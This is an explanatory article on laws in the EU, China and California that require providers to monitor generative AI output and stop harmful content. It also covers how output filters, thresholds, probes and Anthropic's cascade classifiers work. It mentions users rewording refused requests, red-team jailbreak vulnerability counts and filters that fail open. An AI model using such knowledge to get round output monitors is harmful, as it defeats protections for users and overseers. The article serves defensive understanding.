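# Legal requirements to monitor generative AI in real time and stop harmful output

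## What a monitoring and stopping mechanism consists of

A monitoring and stopping mechanism for generative AI is a set of programs and procedures that checks a system's output while people are using it and halts output that turns harmful. Generative AI here means models that produce text, images, video or speech on request. Some laws now require the provider, the company that offers an AI model or service to others, to run such a mechanism, and some also require an outside audit of it. Services and laws define harmful output differently, but most include hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm.

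### How output reaches the user

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in the user's request and everything it has written so far, computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one and adds it to the text. The complete answer does not exist until the last step, even inside the provider's computers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an example in its instructions for developers, where a joke arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", then "trust", then "atoms".

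A long answer takes time to write. A service can hold the text back until it is complete, which is the default when other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, or it can send each piece as soon as it is written. The second method, called streaming, makes a chatbot seem to type. It shortens the wait, but users read the beginning of an answer before any person or program can judge the whole, and OpenAI warns developers that partial answers are harder to moderate.

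Image models normally deliver a finished picture, so the service can check the whole picture before the user sees any of it.

### Refusal training and filters

Providers can keep harmful output from users in two ways. One is to train the model to refuse. The developer gives the model many harmful requests paired with the refusals it should produce, or has people rate its answers, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters until refusals become likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the whole model, so nobody can test it separately or make it stronger for one customer than for another.

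The other is a filter, software separate from the generative model. It scores requests or output and can block them. The scores come from a classifier, a model trained to rate how likely text, images or sound are to belong to a harmful category. A provider can test a filter by itself, replace it quickly or make it stricter without changing the generative model.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to add a filter to a model that already refuses harmful requests. Training a model to be harmless tends to make it less helpful, so developers limit that training, and the trained refusals are unstable. A harmful answer that gets past them reaches the user unless something outside the model checks it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides that leads, several paragraphs into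 the answer, to a recipe for making a poison. A filter that checked only the question would have let it pass. According to the same paper, most commercial services built on language models now have one classifier for the request and another for the response.

Refusal training still matters when a filter is in place, because a filter can cut off a harmful answer but cannot write a better one. If the model complied with every request, the filter would also have to catch every harmful answer.

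### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a meal plan to lose some weight before a wedding.

The request goes to the filter first. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. If a request is harmful, the service returns an error message instead of an answer. The request in this example is ordinary, so it passes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a filter for requests, lists several alternatives to blocking a doubtful request: asking the user for clarification, handing the request to a larger model, recording it, and passing it to a human reviewer.

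Lenin and colleagues define the onset of an unsafe response as the first character of the earliest passage that makes it unsafe. For example, a model might give two paragraphs of sound advice about vegetables and portion sizes, then tell the user in the third that skipping breakfast and lunch would bring faster results and that hunger is a sign of progress. The onset is in the third paragraph.

Meanwhile, a second check runs on the output. The filter in *HaloGuard 2.0* estimates after every token how likely it is that the response so far is unsafe, given what the user asked. This score stays low during the part about vegetables and should climb in the third paragraph. OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers can switch on alongside a response, returns scores for a streamed answer only when the full text is ready. Those scores are good enough for a record, but they arrive too late to keep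 the third paragraph off the screen.

A score is not yet a decision. The provider, or the company that builds the chatbot, also has to set a threshold, the score at or above which the filter acts. For the skipped meals a great deal hangs on this setting. Microsoft sorts text about self-harm into four levels (safe, low, medium and high) and gives examples of each. Instructions for "drastic and unhealthy weight loss" are at the low level, while advice on how to perform self-harm is at medium. The default filter blocks from medium upwards. Unless the classifier treats skipping meals as self-harm proper, then, the third paragraph would go through with every part of the filter in working order. A customer can choose to act from the low level instead, which catches more. (Confusingly, the table in which Microsoft explains the settings labels this one "Least restrictive".)

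If a company chooses the strict setting in Microsoft's service, finished segments of a streamed answer go to the user until the filter detects content at a blocked level. The stream then ends, and the last piece carries a code that gives the content filter as the reason. The company that runs the chatbot decides what appears on the screen. It can leave the answer broken off or replace the remainder with safer text, such as a suggestion to talk to a doctor. Microsoft also offers a milder setting, in which the filter labels flagged content but blocks nothing, so the company monitors output without stopping it.

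The next component is a log. A useful entry would record the time, the category, the score and the action the filter took. OpenAI recommends using its moderation scores in audit trails and in queues of cases awaiting human review. Filters do not necessarily keep such a log. Microsoft, for example, does not store requests or responses for content filtering, so a company that needs a history of flagged answers should plan to keep its own.

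An auditor, perhaps months later, can sample the stopped answers in the log and judge whether the filter was right to stop them. Cases in which the two checks disagree deserve a close look, such as the meal plan, where the request passed but the response did not. Lenin and colleagues organised both filters around the same written policies partly to make such comparisons possible. The flagged cases do not include harmful answers that scored low, so to find those the auditor has to send in test requests or examine some of the traffic that went through.

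### The two kinds of error

A filter can let harmful content through (a false negative) or block acceptable content (a false positive). The table shows both errors for 1,000 responses from a diet chatbot, 50 of which encourage unhealthy eating. The numbers are invented. In most services the harmful share would be far smaller, so at the same error rates, false positives would make up more of what the filter blocks.

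| Threshold 0.5 | Harmful responses | Acceptable responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops the response | 40 (correct) | 30 (false positives) | 70 |
| Filter lets the response through | 10 (false negatives) | 920 (correct) | 930 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. Recall does not account for false alarms, so a filter that stopped all 1,000 responses would have a recall of 100%, even though the chatbot would be unusable. A recall figure therefore means little without the number of false alarms.

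Many of those false alarms would come from answers that handle a harmful subject appropriately. A chatbot that explains why skipping meals is dangerous uses much the same words as one that recommends skipping them. OpenAI cautions that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content.

Now move the threshold and leave everything else alone, with the same classifier, the same 1,000 responses and the same scores:

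| Threshold | Harmful responses stopped | Harmful responses missed | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47 | 3 | 94% | 95 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 30 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 22 | 56% | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 7 more harmful answers but wrongly stops 65 more good ones. Raising it to 0.8 wrongly stops 24 fewer good answers but misses 12 more harmful ones. When a classifier's scores for harmful and harmless content overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and only a better classifier can reduce both.

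There is also no natural place to put the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for people learning machine learning, advises against the seemingly neutral value of 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other or when the thing to be caught is rare. Both conditions usually hold for harmful output. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves the choice to whoever runs the service, because a consumer chatbot and a research tool may reasonably apply different thresholds to the same scores. Li and colleagues take the same view and add a second setting to their filter, the number of harmful tokens it must detect before it ends the response. Raising this number reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text reach the screen before the response ends.

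A fixed threshold, such as 0.5, may also stop a different set of answers after the model that produces the scores is upgraded. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, and tells developers who have set their own cut-offs that they may need to recalibrate them.

Streaming adds timing errors that the tables don't show. Lenin and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The filter may stop a response that would have continued harmlessly. For example, "Some people skip breakfast" could lead into a warning. Or the filter may stop a harmful response only after the user has read the harmful part, which still counts as a success in the tables.

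### When the filter itself breaks

Everything so far assumes that the filter is running. A fail-safe system can still break down, but the breakdown leaves it in its less harmful state. Truck air brakes are a standard example. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a leak in the line applies them and stops the truck, even if nobody has noticed the leak.

Such a design depends on knowing which state is less harmful, and people can disagree about that. An electric lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape from a fire but also lets burglars in. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has separate terms for protecting safety and protecting security when a system fails. A *fail safe* system shuts down in a way that prevents damage to specified things, including life and property, though security may suffer. A *fail secure* system stays secure, though the failure may still do damage.

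When an AI filter fails, the system can let everything through or let nothing through, which engineers call failing open and failing closed. Microsoft's service fails open. If the filter is down or too slow to finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", and the response comes back with the ordinary code for success. The accompanying data includes an error note indicating that no check took place, and Microsoft advises developers to look for it.

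OpenAI's tools differ in how they handle a check that cannot be completed. Its moderation tool returns an error instead of a score, and the developer has to decide what to do; OpenAI's sample code halts at that point. A separate OpenAI toolkit for adding checks to an application continues by default as though the check had found nothing. The toolkit's *Quickstart* calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode" and calls the strict alternative, which raises an error, "Fail-Secure Mode". If harmful output is the danger to be prevented, an engineer would call the strict mode fail-safe. A provider's description of its filter as fail-safe therefore does not make clear what happens to a response when the check cannot be completed.

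Failing closed also has a drawback, because any fault in the filter would shut down the chatbot for everyone, including the great majority of users whose conversations are harmless and anyone in the middle of asking for help. A provider can reduce the disruption by keeping a spare filter, or by restricting the chatbot to safer subjects until the main filter is back. Both measures cost money, while letting traffic through unfiltered costs nothing at the time. A law that requires a filter but has no rule for when the filter is down leaves the choice to the provider.

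## What the law requires providers to do

Laws on harmful AI output rarely mention filters. Most require providers to prevent a certain result or to act when a certain event occurs. The type of duty determines when a company breaks the law. Under the EU's rules, a provider can be in breach on the day it launches a product, before anyone has made a harmful image with it, whereas China's main rule on illegal content applies only once the provider discovers such content.

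### The EU ban on sexual images made without consent

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists prohibited practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two entries, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, video, sound or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. Neither covers ordinary written answers, so the ban does not apply to the diet chatbot in the earlier example, whatever it recommends.

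Recitals, the explanatory notes before a regulation's articles, help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own. Under Recital 12, "realistic" means that the person's face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is not. The ban would therefore cover a believable nude picture of a real politician on the moon, but not a crude cartoon of the same politician. It also excludes pictures of people who do not exist, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, and medical images made with the patient's consent. It allows brightening an existing nude photo, but not editing it to expose more of the body.

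A classifier can estimate whether an image shows intimate parts, but it cannot determine from the image whether the person consented, and a realistic face may not belong to a real person. A provider can avoid the problem by blocking all realistic nudity, though this also blocks legal images. If it wants to offer explicit images of consenting adults, under recital 12 it should distribute the product in a way that lets it reliably collect and prove consent.

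The regulation bans any system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. This rule is aimed at nudifiers, websites and apps that undress people in uploaded photos. General image generators and chatbots have other purposes, but some of them can do the same thing. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that the ban can apply to these too, and that one of them, the chatbot Grok, drew the most public attention. Whether the ban applies to such a system depends on its safeguards.

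The Act uses the term "deployers" for organisations that use someone else's system. Deployers break the law only if they use the system in order to make the banned material. An advertising agency may keep using a generator for ordinary pictures even if the provider failed to add the required safeguards, and the agency does not break the law if the generator accidentally produces a nude image. People who use AI for private purposes do not count as deployers, so criminal law would apply instead to a teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image.

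### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

The ban applies to a general image generator only if it meets two conditions. The banned material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent such material and correct any observed or reported misuse.

For example, if a photo-editing service has a model that can draw nude bodies and lets users upload pictures of real people, a nude picture of a real person is plainly foreseeable. It is reproducible if users can get such pictures again with similar requests; a one-off result would probably not be enough. The test still covers pictures that users get by rewording a refused request, because recital 12 requires providers to allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards. The regulation excludes results that need significant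 technical modification, such as retraining the model to remove its refusals. According to Köver, whoever removes the safeguards from an open model becomes liable for the altered version as a new system.

The service's legality depends on its safeguards. Recital 12 lists examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts as they arrive, classifying and filtering content, restricting use, and acting on notices of abuse. A provider may combine these in any way, and no single one is compulsory.

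The safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. According to the recital, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material. This is weaker than the article's own wording, "reliably prevent". A filter that stops 95% of attempts reduces the likelihood, but if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter tends to block a request it has blocked before, but a determined user changes the wording to get around this. EU courts do not let a recital override an article, so a provider that relied on the weaker wording would be taking a risk.

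The reference to the state of the art also means that an unchanged safeguard can become inadequate because other companies' safeguards have improved.

The regulation has no rule for when a filter fails. If a generator lets requests through unchecked during a filter outage, as Microsoft's text service does, it has to rely on its other safeguards until the filter works again. If those safeguards are little more than a line in the terms of use, the provider would struggle to argue that the arrangement is reliable.

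The duty also continues after launch, because the provider has to correct misuse that comes to light, and so needs some way of learning about it. Recital 12 suggests that a provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse as far as privacy law allows. This is only a suggestion, but it is the closest the ban and its recitals come to requiring monitoring. A company that has released a model for download has fewer ways to correct misuse, and the recital takes the method of release into account.

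### Fines and enforcement in the EU

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts for small and medium-sized companies and the higher for all others. The ceiling is therefore €140,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million and €1.4 billion for a group with a turnover of €20 billion. It is highest relative to turnover for companies just too large to count as medium-sized. A company with a turnover of €100 million, for example, could in principle owe €35 million.

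National authorities and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, share enforcement. People can complain to these authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Some countries are better prepared than others. Köver reports that Germany's network regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

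On the ban's first morning, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main response to the law seems to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. This records the user's claim, which the person in the photo may know nothing about.

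One morning is too short a time to judge the law. The Commission has also begun using a separate law on online platforms to put pressure on the services through which people find nudifiers. It has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudifiers from spreading.

On the same day, the Commission published draft guidelines that explain how the bans apply, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, but providers have good reason to study them because neither the articles nor the recitals quantify "sufficiently reduce".

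### China's duty to stop illegal content

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

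Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to act promptly, for example by stopping generation, halting transmission or removing the content. The provider must then correct the problem, for instance by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If it discovers that a user is doing something illegal with the service, it must take steps such as warning the user, limiting functions or suspending their service, and must also keep the records and report the case.

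Article 4 covers a far wider range of content than the EU ban: incitement to subversion or separatism, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Developers can train a nudity classifier on examples that most people agree on, but they have much less guidance on what counts as "harm to the nation's image." A cautious provider therefore has a strong reason to set a low threshold for flagging it and accept the false alarms.

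Article 14's duty to stop harmful output covers only output that the provider "discovers", so taken alone, the article would give companies a reason not to check. Other articles weaken that incentive. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, Article 15 requires it to run a complaints channel, and Article 18 lets users complain directly to the authorities.

Article 14 does not define "promptly" in seconds or hours. "Stopping generation" could mean cutting off an answer mid-sentence or preventing the model from producing the same thing for the next user. A provider without a filter might comply by removing an illegal answer soon after a complaint. But a provider that filters text as it streams has arguably discovered illegal content as soon as the filter flags it. On this reading, installing a real-time filter would give the provider a new duty to stop an illegal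 answer as soon as it is flagged.

Article 13 requires providers to offer a safe, stable and sustained service so that people can use it normally. This makes it harder to decide what a chatbot should do when its filter fails, because shutting down interrupts the service and running unfiltered makes it unsafe.

The Measures set no fine of their own. Article 21 relies on the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws contain no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, circulate criticism of the provider and order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which may be worse than a fine for a company with a single chatbot. Providers can also face criminal prosecution.

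### Duties towards users in danger

China has since added rules for chatbots that act as companions. Five government bodies issued them jointly on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules apply to public services that imitate a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication to keep up an emotional exchange with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples, and notes that the rules include measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

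Providers of these services must detect when a user is in danger and intervene, which requires a different kind of check from the one in Article 14. For example, a user might tell a companion chatbot over several evenings that life has become pointless, and the chatbot might reply each time with sympathy and a question about the user's day. A filter that scores only the chatbot's output may flag nothing. To detect the danger, the provider has to examine the user's messages, probably several together, since each might seem like ordinary sadness on its own.

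California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots' output as well as users' messages. An operator may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

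Checking that a protocol exists is much easier than checking that it works. An operator whose classifier misses half of the users in danger could still point to the protocol on its website. But a court or a journalist can at least compare the published protocol with the chatbot's behaviour.

SB 243 also applies only to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with the user. A meal planner that answers questions about recipes would probably not be covered, even if it recommended skipping meals.

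Two newer state laws, California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B, also require protocols or list behaviour that a chatbot must avoid. Most of the duties in SB 1119 begin in July 2027, and New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. A provider can less easily comply only in its paperwork when a law lists forbidden behaviour than when it requires a protocol, because a transcript of the chatbot's answers can show a breach directly.

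### Which rules call for monitoring in real time

Neither the EU ban nor China's 2023 Measures explicitly requires providers to check output as the model generates it. Rules about users in danger come closer to requiring this, because a hotline referral is of little use if it arrives the next day. One way to compare these duties is to ask whether a provider could comply with each without live checks.

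| Duty | Could a provider comply without a live check? |
|---|---|
| EU: prevent the banned sexual imagery | Possibly, if the model learned so little about nudity that it cannot draw it |
| China, 2023: stop illegal content once discovered | Arguably, by acting on complaints and later reviews |
| China, 2026: detect users in danger and intervene | Hardly, since the danger may pass or worsen within minutes |
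| California SB 243: prevent suicide and self-harm content | Possibly, by training the model to refuse |
| California SB 243: refer users who express suicidal thoughts | Hardly, since the referral must respond to what the user writes |

These are interpretations of the wording, and a regulator might disagree with them, particularly if a provider relied on training alone and its model still produced harmful output. The question also matters less for images than for text, because a service can check a finished picture before showing it, so a "real time" check only makes the user wait a little longer.

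The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, also lets developers choose their methods. Its chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most capable models and covers large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Developers that sign the code promise to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The chapter lists monitoring and filtering a model's input or output as one example of a suitable measure, alongside others such as refusal training and releasing a model in stages.

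### A flexible standard or a number

Laws that don't specify a method also tend not to specify how well the chosen method must work. A legislature could instead set a numerical standard, such as requiring a filter to catch at least 95% of harmful requests in a prescribed test.

Supporters of flexible wording can point out that systems vary. A recall of 95% may be easy for a filter that looks for nudity in pictures but unattainable for one that looks for encouragement of unhealthy eating. A fixed target that is ambitious in 2026 may also be ordinary two years later, and amending a statute is slow, whereas a "state of the art" standard changes with the technology without an amendment.

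A provider can also meet a numerical target without improving its classifier. If the law required a recall of 90%, the provider of the diet chatbot could comply by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which would triple the false alarms. The law could limit false alarms as well, but then perhaps no threshold would meet both requirements, and the provider would have to find a better classifier or withdraw the product.

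In the EU, a duty to block content must also be proportionate on constitutional grounds, because it restricts free expression and the freedom to run a business. In recital 14, the European Union defends the ban partly on the ground that it requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures from providers whose systems have other purposes. Worries about overreach were common before the law passed. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban but insisted that it be drafted carefully so that it would not catch legitimate uses.

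Outsiders can hardly tell whether a provider meets a flexible standard. Mantzarlis had this problem when testing ten nudifier sites. To avoid undressing a real person, he used a photorealistic AI-generated picture. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the figure was not an identifiable person, so the nude pictures were not themselves illegal, and a site's operator could always reply that the site would have stopped a photo of a real victim. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full insight into how the sites process photos or legal protection for tests with donated photos of real people. A numerical standard would require the same insight or protection, because somebody would still have to test the sites.

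Flexible wording also lets the industry influence its own standard. If every company's filter misses a tenth of the attempts, that miss rate counts as state of the art. Recital 12 limits this somewhat because the safeguards must also "demonstrably" work, but how well they must work is still a matter of opinion.

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that a company would know what to build before it risked a fine of 7% of its turnover. Most start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers to argue about the meaning of "sufficiently reduce". Regulators would also benefit, because an agency with a few dozen staff can check a hundred test reports against a fixed figure far more quickly than it can judge a hundred sets of safeguards on their merits. Agencies in different countries would also be more likely to reach the same verdict.

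It is hard to choose a legal limit on the miss rate. If the law allowed a miss rate of 5%, a service that receives 100 requests a day for nude pictures of real people could comply while letting through 5 pictures a day, and a service popular with abusers that receives 10,000 could comply while letting through 500. A limit on the number of pictures would fix that but would punish large services for being large. Any percentage also depends on the test. A filter that catches 95% of blunt requests may catch far fewer disguised ones, and once the test questions leak, developers can train their filters on them.

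For child sexual abuse material, a required detection rate below 100% would look like permitting some abuse, and a filter could probably reach 100% only by blocking a lot of innocent material. A legislature can partly answer this objection by treating the rate as a minimum, so that a provider that met it would still be liable for ignoring misuse it knew about.

On balance, the statute should set out the flexible duty and leave the prescribed test, minimum recall and maximum rate of false alarms to a document that experts can revise every year or so. China already does something similar in its technical standard GB/T 45654-2025, which sets pass marks for generative AI services. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines could include such figures. Without them, national authorities may well interpret "sufficiently reduce" differently, and providers would learn of those interpretations only when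 the authorities issue the first fines.

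## How a filter recognises harmful text

The detector inside a filter mainly determines whether a provider can catch most harmful text without blocking much harmless text. The detector that needs the least computing power is a list of forbidden words. The most capable detectors are language models, but running one on every conversation takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use a less demanding detector to choose which conversations a more demanding one examines.

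### Keyword lists

A keyword filter compares text with a list of words and phrases and reports any match. It needs very little computing power, and anyone can check which word or phrase made it stop an answer. China's technical standard for generative AI sets a minimum size for such lists.

Suppose the diet chatbot's operator bans the words "starve", "purge" and "laxative". The filter would let through the answer that recommended skipping breakfast and lunch, because it contains none of these words, but would block "never starve yourself". Adding "skip" to the list would stop the harmful answer, but also any suggestion to skip the dressing. If the filter searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, banning "rape" would also block any recipe with grapes.

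Lists still work well for strings that have hardly any innocent use, such as the address of a known abuse site, and the operator can add a new string within minutes.

### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A classifier learns from examples. People label thousands of texts as harmful or acceptable, and a training program gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word appears mostly in harmful texts and negative if it appears mostly in acceptable ones. A simple classifier scores a new text by adding up the weights of its words.

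Suppose "skipping" has a weight of 1.5, "faster" 1.0, "dangerous" −2.0 and all other words 0. Suppose also that the sum starts at −1.0 because most texts are harmless. "Skipping meals brings faster results" then adds up to 1.5. Statisticians call this total the logit. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and 1.5 becomes 0.82. "Skipping meals is dangerous" has a logit of −1.5 and a score of 0.18.

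"Skipping meals isn't dangerous" would also score 0.18, because "isn't" has no weight. Better classifiers can learn the difference because they use a small language model to represent each word in its context before they compute the score. This takes more computing power than adding up word weights, but usually much less than running the chatbot.

Labelled examples can cost more than the computing. They also limit what the classifier learns. If all the examples of encouragement to starve come from forums for teenagers, the classifier may miss the same encouragement in a chatbot's polite prose. And if the provider changes its rules, for instance to treat skipped meals as self-harm, somebody has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

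### Language models that read a written policy

A provider can also use a language model to check a conversation against written rules. The model receives the policy, the user's request and the response, and returns a verdict, often with a category and an explanation. The provider of the diet chatbot might instruct the model to flag advice to skip meals, but not warnings against doing so or answers about religious fasting. A classifier that learns from labels would need many examples of fasting to make that exception, whereas the provider can write it into the policy in half a sentence and revise it the day a regulator publishes new guidelines.

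The drawback is the amount of computation required. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a fairly small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. If it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, it needs more computation and the user waits longer. Vague categories such as "harm to the nation's image" will probably also lead to inconsistent verdicts unless the policy defines them.

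Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses written rules earlier, during training. It generates artificial conversations from the rules, which it calls a constitution, and trains classifiers on those conversations. The finished classifier doesn't have to read the rules each time it checks a text, but Anthropic has to retrain it when the rules change.

### Probes

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers (the successive stages of the calculation) produces thousands of numbers called activations. These encode what the model has computed about the text so far, and some patterns in them tend to accompany harmful content. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score in the same way as the word-weight classifier above, but uses activations instead of words.

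A probe adds little computation because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the amount for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, which is about 377,000 operations per token. The separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 21,000 times as many.

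Only someone with access to the model's internal activity can use a probe, which rules out a company that rents a model over the internet. A probe also works only for the model it was made for. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models. Probes can also be less accurate than separate classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

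### Judging the response together with the request

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, combines a probe with a language model trained as a classifier. It covers only content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's previous filter had one classifier for the request and another that examined the response alone. But a response can be impossible to judge without the request. If a diet chatbot writes "Yes, another month should be fine", the user may have asked about keeping a jar of pickles or about living on 500 calories a day. Harmful answers about weapons can also look harmless out of context.

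The new design therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the request. It checks the request first, then the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. The system stores its calculations for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. Anthropic didn't need to train a classifier specially for this, because its existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

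To compare the designs, Anthropic used red-teaming, which means hiring people to try to get harmful output from a system. The testers looked for a single approach that would work on all of eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the previous filter in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, which is less than half the rate. The filters were guarding different Claude models, though the researchers don't expect this to have made much difference.

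The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the previous filter, because a larger model now had to read every response.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Anthropic reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more computation. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to another check, so the first threshold can be low. But a harmful answer that scores below that threshold never reaches the second stage. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful answers and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93%.

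In Anthropic's first cascade, both stages were separate language models. The smaller model cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the larger model on all traffic costs 1, the first stage costs 0.33 and the second 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that total because it processed all the traffic.

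The next step was to replace that stage with a probe. In the final version, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total should be about 0.055, an eighth of the first cascade's. Anthropic measured a roughly eightfold reduction in compute.

### How the probe scores a response

Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the guarded model. On a test set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. Versions that used fewer layers did worse. The probe did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger.

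The probe computes a logit at every token. A single odd token in a harmless sentence can produce a high logit, and a filter that acted on it immediately would end the answer unnecessarily. Anthropic therefore averages the logits over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. For example, if 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6, the average is about −3.4. This gives a score of 0.03, so the answer continues, whereas the odd token alone would score 0.998.

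Averaging also delays detection. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 where the harmful passage begins, a 16-token average doesn't reach zero until the eighth harmful token. Anthropic tried windows of different lengths and got the best results at around 16 tokens. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives the most weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 logits.

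Training such a probe is awkward because each training conversation has only one label, while the probe must score every token. For example, two conversations may open with the same sound advice about vegetables, but one goes on to recommend skipping meals and is labelled "harmful", while the other stays sensible and is labelled "harmless". During the shared opening, the probe receives identical activations with opposite labels. Ordinary training penalises the probe at every token for differing from the label, so the best it can do is score the opening at 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

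Anthropic changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Each token's penalty now has a weight of

e^z ÷ (the sum of e^z over all tokens in the exchange),

where z is the averaged logit at that token. Tokens at which the probe indicates harm therefore count heavily, and tokens at which it indicates none hardly count.

For example, if a conversation has only four points, with averaged logits of −4, −4, −2 and 3, the last point receives 99% of the weight. The table compares the resulting penalty with a plain average over the four points.

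| Label of the conversation | Penalty, plain average | Penalty, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 0.80 | 3.02 |

If the conversation is harmful, the provider wants logits like these, which are low during the opening and high once the harm appears. The plain average penalises the probe heavily for the low logits in the opening, while the weighted loss barely does. If the conversation is harmless, the 3 at the end is a confident false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it almost four times as much as the plain average does. The weighted loss therefore suits a filter for streamed text, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

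A probe that scores everything as harmless would also be penalised. If all four logits in a harmful conversation were −4, the four points would have equal weight and the penalty would be about 4.

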